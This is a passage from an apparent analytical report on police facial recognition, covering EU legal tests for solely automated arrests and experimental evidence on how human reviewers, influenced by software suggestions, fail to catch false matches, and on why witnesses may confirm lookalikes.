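| **Test** | "Based solely on automated processing" | "Based solely on the output" | "No meaningful human involvement" |
| **Effects covered** | Adverse legal effects and other significant effects | Adverse legal effects | Adverse legal effects and similarly significant adverse effects |
| **Can another law authorise it?** | Yes, with safeguards | No | Yes |
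| **Applies to retrospective matches** | Now | From December 2027 at the earliest | Now |

### Three arrests

In the shop robbery example, now set in a country where all the EU rules apply, the software suggests a match with a man who lives near the shop, and police arrest him. Whether that is lawful depends on what happened between the match and the arrest.

In one version, the officer approves the arrest without opening the images. This fails every test in the table. The officer had the authority to reject the match but did not use it, and nothing except the output supports the arrest. A second signature from someone who also had not looked at the images would not help. This failure is hard to prove because a careless approval can look identical to a careful one in the file, which is a good reason to make officers record what they compared and why they accepted the match.

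The case is harder if two trained reviewers study the images separately and both confirm the resemblance, but nothing else links the man to the robbery. On one reading, the arrest does not rest solely on the software's output, because both reviewers made their own judgment and could have rejected the match. The Commission's example of a forbidden arrest is one made "without any further checks", and two careful comparisons are checks of a kind. The ban would then cover only decisions in which people play no real part.

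On the stricter reading, the reviewers have only confirmed the resemblance that led the software to pick the man out, and have added no fact about him or the crime. The structure of the AI Act supports this reading, because the two-person check and the ban are separate provisions, and the Commission treats them as cumulative. If two confirmations always satisfied the ban, the ban would add little where the check applies. This argument is not conclusive, since the ban would still matter in countries that exempt their police from the check.

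The Commission's examples of further checks fit neither reading perfectly. Officers could find out whether the man was somewhere else, or whether he cannot be the person they want for some other reason. Such checks can clear a suspect, but failing to clear him does not connect him with the robbery. An officer who looked for an alibi and found none might satisfy the Commission without any corroboration. The guidelines are also not binding, and they deal with live recognition. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that authoritative interpretation is a matter for the CJEU.

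The stricter reading is better because the ban is supposed to protect the presumption of innocence, and a second opinion about a face adds no evidence of what the man did. But the text does not settle the question. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, which is all that currently applies to a CCTV search, the arrest would probably not count as solely automated. The man would have to rely on national law, which may require stronger grounds for an arrest than a resemblance.

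In the third version, which is easier, phone company records show that the man's phone called a known accomplice from beside the shop a minute before the robbery. Police requested the records because of the match, but the match did not influence what was in them, so they are independent evidence. If the officer weighs them together with the match, the arrest no longer rests solely on the output. The records might not make much difference if they showed only that the phone used a mast serving both the shop and the man's home, because the same would be expected of any neighbour's phone.

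### Is a street stop an adverse legal effect?

An arrest clearly has an adverse legal effect, but live facial recognition usually leads first to a stop in the street. The AI Act does not define "adverse legal effect". If a stop has one too, police need more than an alert before stopping someone.

A Dutch case shows how narrowly a court can interpret "legal effect". The government had used a system called SyRI, which produced risk reports about individuals, to look for welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report significantly affected the person but had no legal effect. By analogy, neither an alert on an officer's phone nor a conversation the person is free to walk away from has a legal effect.

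A stop that the person must obey is different, because it restricts their liberty by law, even if only for a few minutes. The Working Party's opinion supports treating such a stop as an adverse legal effect. It gives increased surveillance or security measures as a typical example, and being made to stand still and answer questions is at least as intrusive as being watched. But the opinion places its discussion of a passenger refused boarding because of a blacklist under "significantly affecting", the category that the AI Act leaves out, and a short stop arguably belongs there as well.

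The better view is that a compulsory stop counts and a voluntary conversation does not. Police may find this inconvenient, because with live recognition they often have only the alert and a few seconds to look at a face. They could still approach the person and ask for a name without compelling an answer. But the distinction is hard to draw in practice, because many people approached by a police officer do not feel free to leave.

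## How well people detect a false match

Human review protects a suspect only if the reviewer can see that a match is wrong. Psychologists measure this ability by showing people pairs of photographs and asking whether both show the same person, without telling them what any software concluded. In a large 2026 test, untrained people rejected most false matches but did worst on those the software scored highest. They also failed to recognise a third of the true pairs.

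### Why unfamiliar faces are hard to compare

People recognise friends even in blurred snapshots and bad light, but they often fail to see that different photographs show the same stranger. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave 20 British students 40 shuffled photographs, 20 each of two unfamiliar Dutch celebrities, and asked them to make one pile for each person. The median number of piles was 7.5, and nobody made the correct two. Almost all of the Dutch volunteers who knew the two women sorted the photographs perfectly.

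The students rarely put photographs of the two women in the same pile. Instead, they failed to see that very different pictures showed the same person, because light, expression, age and camera all change how a face looks. Someone who knows a face has learned how it varies, but a stranger has to guess whether a difference comes from the face or the photograph. False matches involve the opposite difficulty, which is that two people can look very alike.

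Experiments by Megreya and Burton in 2006 suggest that people treat an unfamiliar face much like any other image, comparing individual features such as the hairline and nose. People who were good at matching strangers' faces were also good at it when the faces were upside down, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025), in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, found the same link in newer data. In the 2006 experiments, skill at matching strangers' faces had almost no correlation with skill at recognising famous or other familiar faces, so an officer who is good at recognising acquaintances may be mediocre at reviewing matches.

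Familiarity matters even more with poor footage. *More than a sum of parts* describes a test in which people who knew the faces in poor CCTV images matched them to photographs with about 90% accuracy, while people who did not know the faces did significantly worse on the same images. People also misjudge how difficult matching is. *Viewers base estimates of face matching accuracy on their own familiarity* (Ritchie, Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports that people judge how accurately faces can be matched by how well they know the faces themselves.

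### A test with 801 reviewers

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, tested people on mistakes made by commercial software. The researchers ran four similarly accurate algorithms on good, passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people and looked for pairs of different people with high similarity scores.

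Because the algorithms score on different scales, the researchers found the thresholds at which each algorithm would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. The scores between these four thresholds form three bands. The higher a false match's band, the stricter the threshold it would pass.

For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each band and added three true pairs. These were also difficult because they had the lowest scores above the strictest threshold. Each of the 801 volunteers saw the 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order and with no time limit. They had no training in comparing faces and saw no scores or decisions from the software. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were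 the same. The main analysis counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. The published statistics imply about 10% for the middle band. The volunteers recognised 67% of the true pairs.

Even an untrained reviewer can catch errors that good software makes. At the strictest setting, the share of errors that reviewers caught fell from 91.5% to 79%. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection rates fell by more than half, but their figures show instead that the share of missed errors more than doubled.

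The 67% figure also matters to police, because a reviewer with this result would discard a third of the correct leads. The estimate is shaky, though, because it comes from only six different true pairs, some of them repeated across versions of the test. All six were chosen because they were difficult for the software.

### Telling skill from caution

A reviewer who rejects every match never accepts a false one, but has shown no skill at comparing faces. Psychologists therefore separate how well someone distinguishes true pairs from false ones, called sensitivity or *d′*, from how readily they answer "same", called the criterion or *c*:

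*d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)*

*c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2*

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true matches that reviewers accept, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false matches that they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

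| | Lowest band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|
| **True pairs accepted** | 67% (*z* = 0.44) | 67% (*z* = 0.44) |
| **False matches accepted** | 8.5% (*z* = −1.37) | 21% (*z* = −0.81) |
| ***d′*** | 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81 | 0.44 + 0.81 = 1.25 |
| ***c*** | (1.37 − 0.44) / 2 = 0.47 | (0.81 − 0.44) / 2 = 0.18 |

Using unrounded data, Edakoth and colleagues get a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of 0.46 for the lowest band, and a *d′* of 1.24 and a *c* of 0.18 for the highest. A *d′* of zero would mean that reviewers accepted true and false pairs equally often. A positive *c* means that they leaned towards answering "different".

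Telling reviewers to be careful makes them less willing to answer "same" (a change in *c*) but no better at telling true matches from false ones (*d′*). If their sensitivity in the highest band stayed at 1.24 and they accepted only 8.5% of the false matches, as they did in the lowest band, the formulas imply that they would recognise only about 45% of the true pairs.

Reviewers may have kept one standard throughout, with *c* falling because the false matches in the highest band looked more like true pairs. This explanation is simpler than Edakoth and colleagues' interpretation that reviewers applied a less cautious standard to that band. Their interpretation is doubtful because the pairs came in random order, so reviewers didn't know which band they were looking at. The calculation also uses the same true pairs for every band, so TPR is fixed and *c* has to fall whenever reviewers accept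 more false matches.

### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring false matches, which tend to be the ones that people can also recognize as false, and leaves the few in which the two faces look most alike.

In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, with 900 in the lowest band, 90 in the middle, 9 in the highest and 1 beyond it. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers would accept about 88 of the 1,000. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 would produce 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept about 2. These numbers are rough, partly because the experiment used the hardest pairs in each band.

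On these figures, the strict threshold protects far more people than it endangers, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk in policing, where one false match can do serious harm. The danger comes from relying on the reviewer to catch nearly all the remaining errors.

Searches of national databases probably return closer lookalikes than those in the experiment. If the offender is not in the British database, the top-ranked stranger corresponds to a false match rate of about one in 16 million, far beyond the experiment's highest band. The researchers did not have enough photographs to test such pairs, but they expect people to do even worse on them.

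The results also differed by algorithm. The table shows the share of false matches that reviewers accepted, calculated from the published values of *d′* and *c*.

| Algorithm | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

In the highest band, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many of algorithm C's false matches as of A's or D's, although all four algorithms missed no more than 1% of true pairs. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on features closer to those people use. Such an algorithm would tend to make errors on the same faces as its reviewer. They propose that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people catch them.

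The proposal is sensible, but the ranking of these four algorithms is weak evidence for choosing between them. Each figure in the table comes from about 200 reviewers looking at only three pairs of faces. The algorithms might have ranked differently with three other pairs.

### From a single pair to a candidate list

Police reviewers usually work from a candidate list, so they have to decide whether the right person is on it and, if so, which candidate that is. Each extra face is another opportunity for a mistake. If a reviewer had an independent 21% chance of accepting each of eight false matches, the chance of accepting at least one would be 85%. Real judgments are not independent, because people compare the candidates with one another, so finding the actual rate requires an experiment.

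The best-known experiment, reported by White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, involved Australian passport staff, who check such lists for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had found that passport officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when the person was standing in front of them. The 2015 experiment used lists of eight faces that Cognitec software had selected from more than a million passport photographs. Half of the lists included an earlier picture of the applicant, and participants had 18 seconds for each list.

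Untrained participants gave the right answer for 47.6% of the lists. Passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work scored 48.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but found no applicants. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%, mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. They missed the right person about as often as the other two groups.

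Ageing explains some of these errors. In a first experiment with students, the two pictures of an adult applicant were on average almost ten years apart. But ageing cannot explain why participants picked someone from a list that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database, which let the software search over a million faces for lookalikes.

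Participants did slightly better when the applicant was not white (52.3% against 48.1%), whereas similar studies usually find more errors with faces of another ethnicity. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white.

People make more mistakes when the candidate list is longer. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that with lists of 100 faces, both experienced reviewers and beginners picked more wrong faces, found fewer right ones, and were slower and less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who had searched without success began to guess. The British database returns up to 50 candidates, and a Michigan search described by Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues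 (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, returned 243 from each of two algorithms.

A shorter list is easier to review only if the faces on it are no more alike. Clothier, Michalski and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether contemporary algorithms were making human facial comparison worse, and Edakoth and colleagues cite it as evidence that newer algorithms can make review harder. The likely reason, as with thresholds, is that better algorithms replace candidates anyone could dismiss with lookalikes. Police who replace their software may see fewer false matches, but they cannot assume that reviewers will still catch the same share of them.

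### How small a face people can compare

All of these tests used reasonably sharp photographs, but CCTV often records a face with very few pixels. Researchers measure the size of a face in an image by the number of pixels between the pupils. Merino and colleagues cite American forensic guidance that facial recognition typically works better with 64 to 128. To test how well people match faces with fewer pixels, they showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of police mugshots. In half the pairs, both pictures showed the same person. One picture in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until the pupils were 5 to 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it again. As in the 2026 test, they used software to select difficult pairs.

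The table gives the percentage of correct answers, the participants' average certainty, and the accuracy of an algorithm called ArcFace on the same pairs.

| Pixels between pupils | All pairs | True pairs | Pairs of different people | Certainty | ArcFace, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| 15 | 58.3 | 54.3 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 100 |
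| 10 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 29.0 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 26.6 |

At 10 pixels, people did about as well as chance, yet they were nearly as confident as at 30. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the picture was good enough to judge. The score of 35.9% at 5 pixels counts "unsure" answers as wrong, including those the software recorded when people ran out of time, so it does not mean that people tended to mistake matches for non-matches or the reverse.

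These numbers are not a universal minimum, because accuracy depends on how difficult the pairs are and who compares them. But training does not remove the problem. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best surveillance images to 45–54% on the worst.

ArcFace did much better than people at every image size except the smallest. An untrained reviewer looking at a picture of 10 to 30 pixels would thus be checking software that is better at the task. But ArcFace was tested on single pairs of images. A search of a large gallery would still return strangers, and a reviewer working from so few pixels would have little chance of rejecting them.

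### What laboratory tests leave out

Real footage usually has several faults at once. A robber on CCTV may be blurred, in shadow and looking down, with a mask over half the face. Edakoth and colleagues used evenly lit faces looking straight at the camera, and Merino and colleagues varied only the resolution of similar pictures, all of men. *Masked and elusive* cites a study in which people recognised unfamiliar faces with 29% accuracy from CCTV images, compared with 64% from better stills. The 2026 results are not enough to estimate how many false matches reviewers would accept with poor CCTV images. Such images hide the differences between two people, but they might also make a cautious reviewer reject more matches.

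The proportion of false pairs also affects how well people detect them. Three quarters of the pairs in the 2026 test were false, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". White and colleagues cite research on identity checks in which people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. They are also rare for officers using live facial recognition in London, who could handle hundreds of alerts before meeting a false one.

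A person's score on one face-matching test is also a weak predictor of their score on another. Tree and colleagues report correlations of only 0.18 to 0.44 between people's scores on different tests of matching unfamiliar faces, even though the tests involve almost the same task. Published error rates are therefore better evidence of which conditions make matching harder than of how often a particular police reviewer will be wrong.

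The volunteers in the 2026 test did not see the software's decision on each pair, whereas police reviewers do, and often see a score or rank as well. Edakoth and colleagues withheld this information because earlier experiments had found that it influences people's answers.

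## How the system's suggestion sways the reviewer

In experiments, people who see a facial recognition system's decision on whether two faces match shift their own answers towards it. They accept more false matches when the system is wrong, but make fewer mistakes overall if it is usually right. Even so, they tend to do worse than the software alone.

### How automation bias works

A reviewer who accepts a false match from the top of a candidate list makes an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. An error of omission means failing to notice something the system did not flag. If the offender's photograph is ninth on the list, a reviewer who loses interest after the first few faces will miss it.

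Divided attention partly explains why the system's suggestion sways reviewers. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the habit of checking an automated system too little. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A reviewer with a queue of searches has good reason to hurry over one that the software seems to have solved. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, list reliability and consistency alongside workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. If nearly every output is right, checking rarely finds an error, and people can easily stop doing it properly.

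Relying on an accurate tool is not in itself a bias. Suppose that pairs of photos showing the same person and pairs showing different people are equally common, and that software classifies 41 in 42 of each type correctly. When it reports a match, the odds are 41 to 1 that it is right. If a reviewer who is right three times in four disagrees, and their errors are independent of the software's, the odds fall to about 14 to 1, so the reviewer should still defer. In a police search the odds may be much worse, because the offender may not be in the gallery, and the reviewer usually doesn't know what the odds are. Reliance becomes automation bias when reviewers trust the output more than its record in that kind of search justifies, or overlook a visible difference because of it.

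Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not the belief came from software. *Verifying unfamiliar identities* reports experiments in which people were more likely to judge that two faces matched after seeing matching names, even when the researchers had told them not to rely on the names. In a police search, automation bias and confirmation bias can work together when the software suggests a man and the reviewer then looks for ways he resembles the person in the image.

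### What a wrong label does

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments motivated by passport gates, where an officer supervises the software's decisions. Each experiment had 30 students, and every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

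In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. The students still did worse when the label was wrong, correctly judging 61% of the pairs of different people, compared with 69% when the label was correct. In the second, the researchers told a new group that most labels were correct but that each pair needed careful checking. Wrong labels reduced this group's accuracy from 70% to 48% on pairs of different people and from 85% to 66% on pairs showing the same person. The labels' effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in accuracy that they account for once other factors are set aside. It was 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second.

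A label may sway people by drawing their attention away from the faces. They would then become worse at telling true pairs from false ones (a lower *d′*). Or they may look just as carefully but answer "same" more readily (a lower *c*).

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343 to 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no labels. For each pair, half of the rest saw the label "same" and half saw "different", so the labels gave no information about the right answer. Volunteers judged 25% of pairs showing different people to be the same person when the label was "same", and 17% when it was "different".

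The table regroups both sets of results by the label's wording. The *d′* and *c* values for Fysh and Bindemann's experiments are calculated from their published averages.

| Experiment | Label | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore labels | "Same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| | "Different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check labels | "Same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
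| | "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Howard and colleagues | "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| | "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| | None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |

In all three experiments, sensitivity (*d′*) is similar under both labels, while the response criterion (*c*) is lower under "same". The labels mainly made people more or less willing to answer "same" and had little effect on how well they could tell the faces apart. A small loss of sensitivity remains possible, because Howard and colleagues rely on overlapping confidence intervals, which do not prove that two values are equal.

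A police candidate list resembles the "same" condition, because the software proposes everyone on it as a possible identity. I would therefore compare the 25% of false matches that people accepted in that condition with the 19% they accepted without a label. That would mean about six more acceptances for every 100 false matches, though the two figures come from different groups of volunteers.

Howard and colleagues also told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. The labels had almost the same effect on both groups, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%). So part of what looks like automation bias may be deference to any earlier opinion, including a colleague's.

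### Rare errors, little time and poor images

Fysh and Bindemann designed their third experiment to build trust in the labels. The first 140 pairs had no wrong labels, and students learned after each of the first 70 answers whether they had been right. Some of the last 70 pairs had wrong labels, which reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points on pairs showing the same person and by 39 points on pairs showing different people.

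This is what we would expect if people check less after a long run of correct outputs, but the 39-point figure is uncertain because it depends on only 30 answers, one per student, about wrongly labelled pairs of different people in the final block. The students may also have got into the habit of answering "same". On pairs of different people labelled "unresolved", accuracy in this experiment was as low as 40%, compared with 63% and 69% in the other two.

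Time pressure also increases reliance on the system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answer without seeing the faces again. Average accuracy rose from 65.3% before the verdict to 78.9% after it, with the largest gain for pairs shown for two seconds. A measure of discrimination that does not depend on response bias (*c*) also improved.

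When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by a relative 44% after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. Participants switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases where they had first guessed and 7% of cases where they had felt certain. Committing to an answer beforehand therefore gave them some protection, but mainly when they were confident in it.

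Anything that makes a face harder to judge may therefore give the software more influence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that face recognition decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. A blurred CCTV still could have the same effect, since it also gives the reviewer less detail to compare.

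### Rank, scores and a criminal record

Police software usually gives reviewers a ranked list instead of a verdict. The best evidence on how rank affects reviewers comes from fingerprints, where examiners also search a database and compare the prints it returns. Dror and Wertheim, in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, changed the order of these lists during normal casework. Their 23 examiners received 3,680 lists containing 55,200 comparisons. Examiners spent longer on the top print and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it really matched.

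This study is important because the participants were working professionals handling what they took to be ordinary cases. Their behaviour was partly reasonable, since the top print in a genuine list is more likely to be right than the others. But the study shows how a ranking can produce both errors of commission at the top and errors of omission further down. The published summary does not separate the participants' ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones and their willingness to declare a match. Spending less time on the lower prints could well affect both.

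Similarity scores have a less consistent effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to compare a picture of an offender with three candidates, all presumably innocent. They randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate's resemblance to the offender at an average of 4.21 for the highest score, 3.58 for the middle score and 3.20 for the lowest (partial eta squared 0.10).

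Although a score can make a face look more similar, the scores did not affect whom participants picked. About three quarters identified one of the innocent men. Of the participants who did, 34.5% chose the man with the highest score, 31.8% the middle and 33.6% the lowest.

In a second task, with different faces, the researchers replaced the scores with invented background information. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the offence, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions, and 26.2% chose the man who had been in prison and could not have committed the crime. This is confirmation bias rather than automation bias, because the background information was unrelated to the software's comparison, but police systems can display such information next to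 the match.

That last result may reflect the online volunteers' inattention more than the effect of alibis. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check, and Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some noticed the word "prison" but not the dates. The two tasks are also hard to compare, because all the faces in the first were white and all those in the second were Black. Because the offender was never among the candidates, the experiment could show only which innocent person participants chose, not how well they could tell the offender from innocent people.

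Similarity scores can even help reviewers. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which were of different people. The participants judged each pair alone and then again with the output of a real algorithm that made no errors on these faces. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity scores, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

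Both groups improved their *d′* by about the same amount, but the group that saw only verdicts was more inclined to answer "same". People who saw scores became much more confident when a score was far from the threshold and changed little when it was close. Those who saw only verdicts became equally confident about clear and borderline cases.

A further group, which saw no output, leaned towards "same" about as much as the verdict group did when unaided. The scores therefore seem to have reduced an existing tendency. They could do so because the algorithm was always right and a borderline score was a reasonable sign that a pair was difficult. But a false match from a gallery of millions may have a high score, and a reviewer who has learned to trust high scores will then be more confident that the wrong person is a match.

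### Why the team does worse than the software

How well people and software work together depends on when people overrule the software. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments on this question with British adults recruited online. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with a simulated system's verdict. Half the pairs showed the same person. In the first four experiments, the researchers used a real algorithm's scores to choose which pairs the simulated system would get wrong, so that its errors would be plausible.

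The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes the experiment by Hua and colleagues.

| Aid | System alone | People alone | People with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Less accurate system | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Very inaccurate system | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Errors on pairs people find easy | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
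| Errors on pairs people find hard | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| Hua and colleagues, limited viewing time | 92.3 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

The accurate systems clearly improved performance, raising *d′* by between 0.71 and 1.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), while the aid had no significant effect on *c*. Howard and colleagues found a change in *c* and not in *d′*, but the same behaviour can produce both results. If people lean towards each label and most labels are right, they accept more true pairs and fewer false ones, so their overall *d′* rises even if they are no better at seeing the differences between faces. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, the labels were right only half the time, so leaning towards them did not raise *d′*.

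People still did much worse than the accurate systems. In the first row, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, while participants who saw its verdicts made about 14. Even if they accepted both of its errors, they must have overruled it about 12 times when it was right. The same participants showed both misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley's terms for relying on automation too much and too little.

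Verdicts from the system that was right 54.8% of the time did not measurably harm participants' performance. Carragher and Hancock repeated that experiment, telling participants only that the system would be right on "most" trials, and again found no significant loss. People seem able to sense that a system is poor when they see many of its verdicts, but they cannot reliably tell which verdict of a good system is wrong.

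Carragher and Hancock expected people to beat a system that made errors only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. People did not beat it, and their accuracy on those pairs fell when the system's label was wrong. This matters because police justify human review partly on the grounds that a person will catch the software's obvious mistakes.

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, compared these data with statistical models of how two judgments can be combined. Mueller and colleagues report that the participants performed about as well as some of the least efficient models predict. But performance varies widely between people. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, those who did best with the system's help also tended to be good at matching faces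 without it.

Combining independent judgments works better. In earlier research that Carragher and Hancock describe, people judged the faces without seeing the software's answer, and a formula then took a weighted average of the two judgments. The result could be more accurate than either alone, because one could make up for the other's errors. The gain is smaller when the same faces are difficult for both, which is partly the case. The correlation between human accuracy and the real algorithm's similarity scores was 0.56 for true pairs. It was only −0.27 for pairs of different people, so a person has more chance of noticing a false match that the software missed.

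Police could not simply replace the reviewer's decision with such an average, because the average would be another automated output. But they could preserve the independence that makes the average useful.

### Are police reviewers any different?

All the face-matching experiments described here used students or members of the public, most of whom had little to lose from a mistake. A police reviewer has more practice, can often spend longer on a case and may take more care. Stewart and Kukucka also cite evidence that professional examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which would protect some innocent people.

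But many people who use these systems at work are not specialists. The Australian passport staff tested by White and colleagues were no better than untrained participants at checking candidate lists. A US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it. Volunteers may be a reasonable stand-in for users like these.

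Specialists are more accurate, but accuracy does not guarantee resistance to suggestion. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to identify faces, scored 76% on a candidate-list test, compared with 46% for students. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study they describe, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

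The effect is therefore likely to run in the same direction in police work, but its size is likely to differ. Police compare worse images and know more about the case, which could increase the effect, while training and real consequences could reduce it. Stewart and Kukucka point out that experience helps only if people find out when they were wrong. Reviewers may learn that they approved a false match if the case collapses, but they may never learn that they rejected the right person.

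## Why a witness may confirm a false match

Once a reviewer has accepted a match, police may ask a witness to the crime whether they recognise the person. The witness may say yes because he looks like the offender, which is also why the software selected him. The identification may therefore not be the independent evidence it appears to be.

### One resemblance, counted twice

Police usually test a witness's memory with a photo lineup, which mixes a picture of the suspect with pictures of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. American lineups normally show six faces and British ones nine, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025). Fillers make guesses less dangerous, because a witness who picks one of six photographs at random has a one in six chance of picking the suspect.

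A lineup protects an innocent suspect only if he looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. If police suspect a man because of a mistaken tip about his car, he probably won't resemble the offender more than they do. If they suspect him because of a false match, he is one of the people in a large gallery who look most like the offender. A witness may then pick him because they remember the offender's face well.

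Rouse, in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), compares a lineup to an experiment. When a witness recognises the suspect, the best explanation is normally that the witness has seen him before. If police found the suspect through a face search, another explanation is that he looks too much like the offender for the witness to tell them apart. Before facial recognition, police seldom came across such a lookalike by chance.

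Witnesses have sometimes mistaken one person for another who looks like them. Richard Jones, an American, was in prison for a robbery when other prisoners told him he looked just like a man called Richard Amos. The witness who had identified Jones later saw photographs of both men side by side and could not tell them apart. A court overturned the conviction after Jones had spent about 17 years in prison.

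Careful review of matches reduces the number of innocent people who reach a lineup, but it does not make the lineup a better test of those who do. Reviewers discard candidates who look different from the person in the probe image. The false matches that remain are the ones people find hardest to reject, and a witness will probably find them hard to reject too.

### Lookalikes from three galleries

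Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested whether a larger gallery worsens this problem. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana and used police mugshots of Black men.

To give the students a memory of an "offender", the researchers showed them a photograph of him and had them sort eight more into two piles, four of the same man and four of men who resembled him. Students could not continue until they had sorted all eight correctly, which typically took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the offender. They could change their minds but not look at an earlier photograph again. Each student did this for six different offenders.

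Some lineups contained a new photograph of the offender. The others contained a lookalike, the stranger the ArcFace algorithm ranked most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Every lineup for a given offender had the same five fillers. They also resembled him somewhat, because the researchers chose the faces ranked 21st to 25th in a search of the 5,000 images.

The table shows whom the students picked, as a percentage of lineups.

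| Suspect in the lineup | Lineups | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
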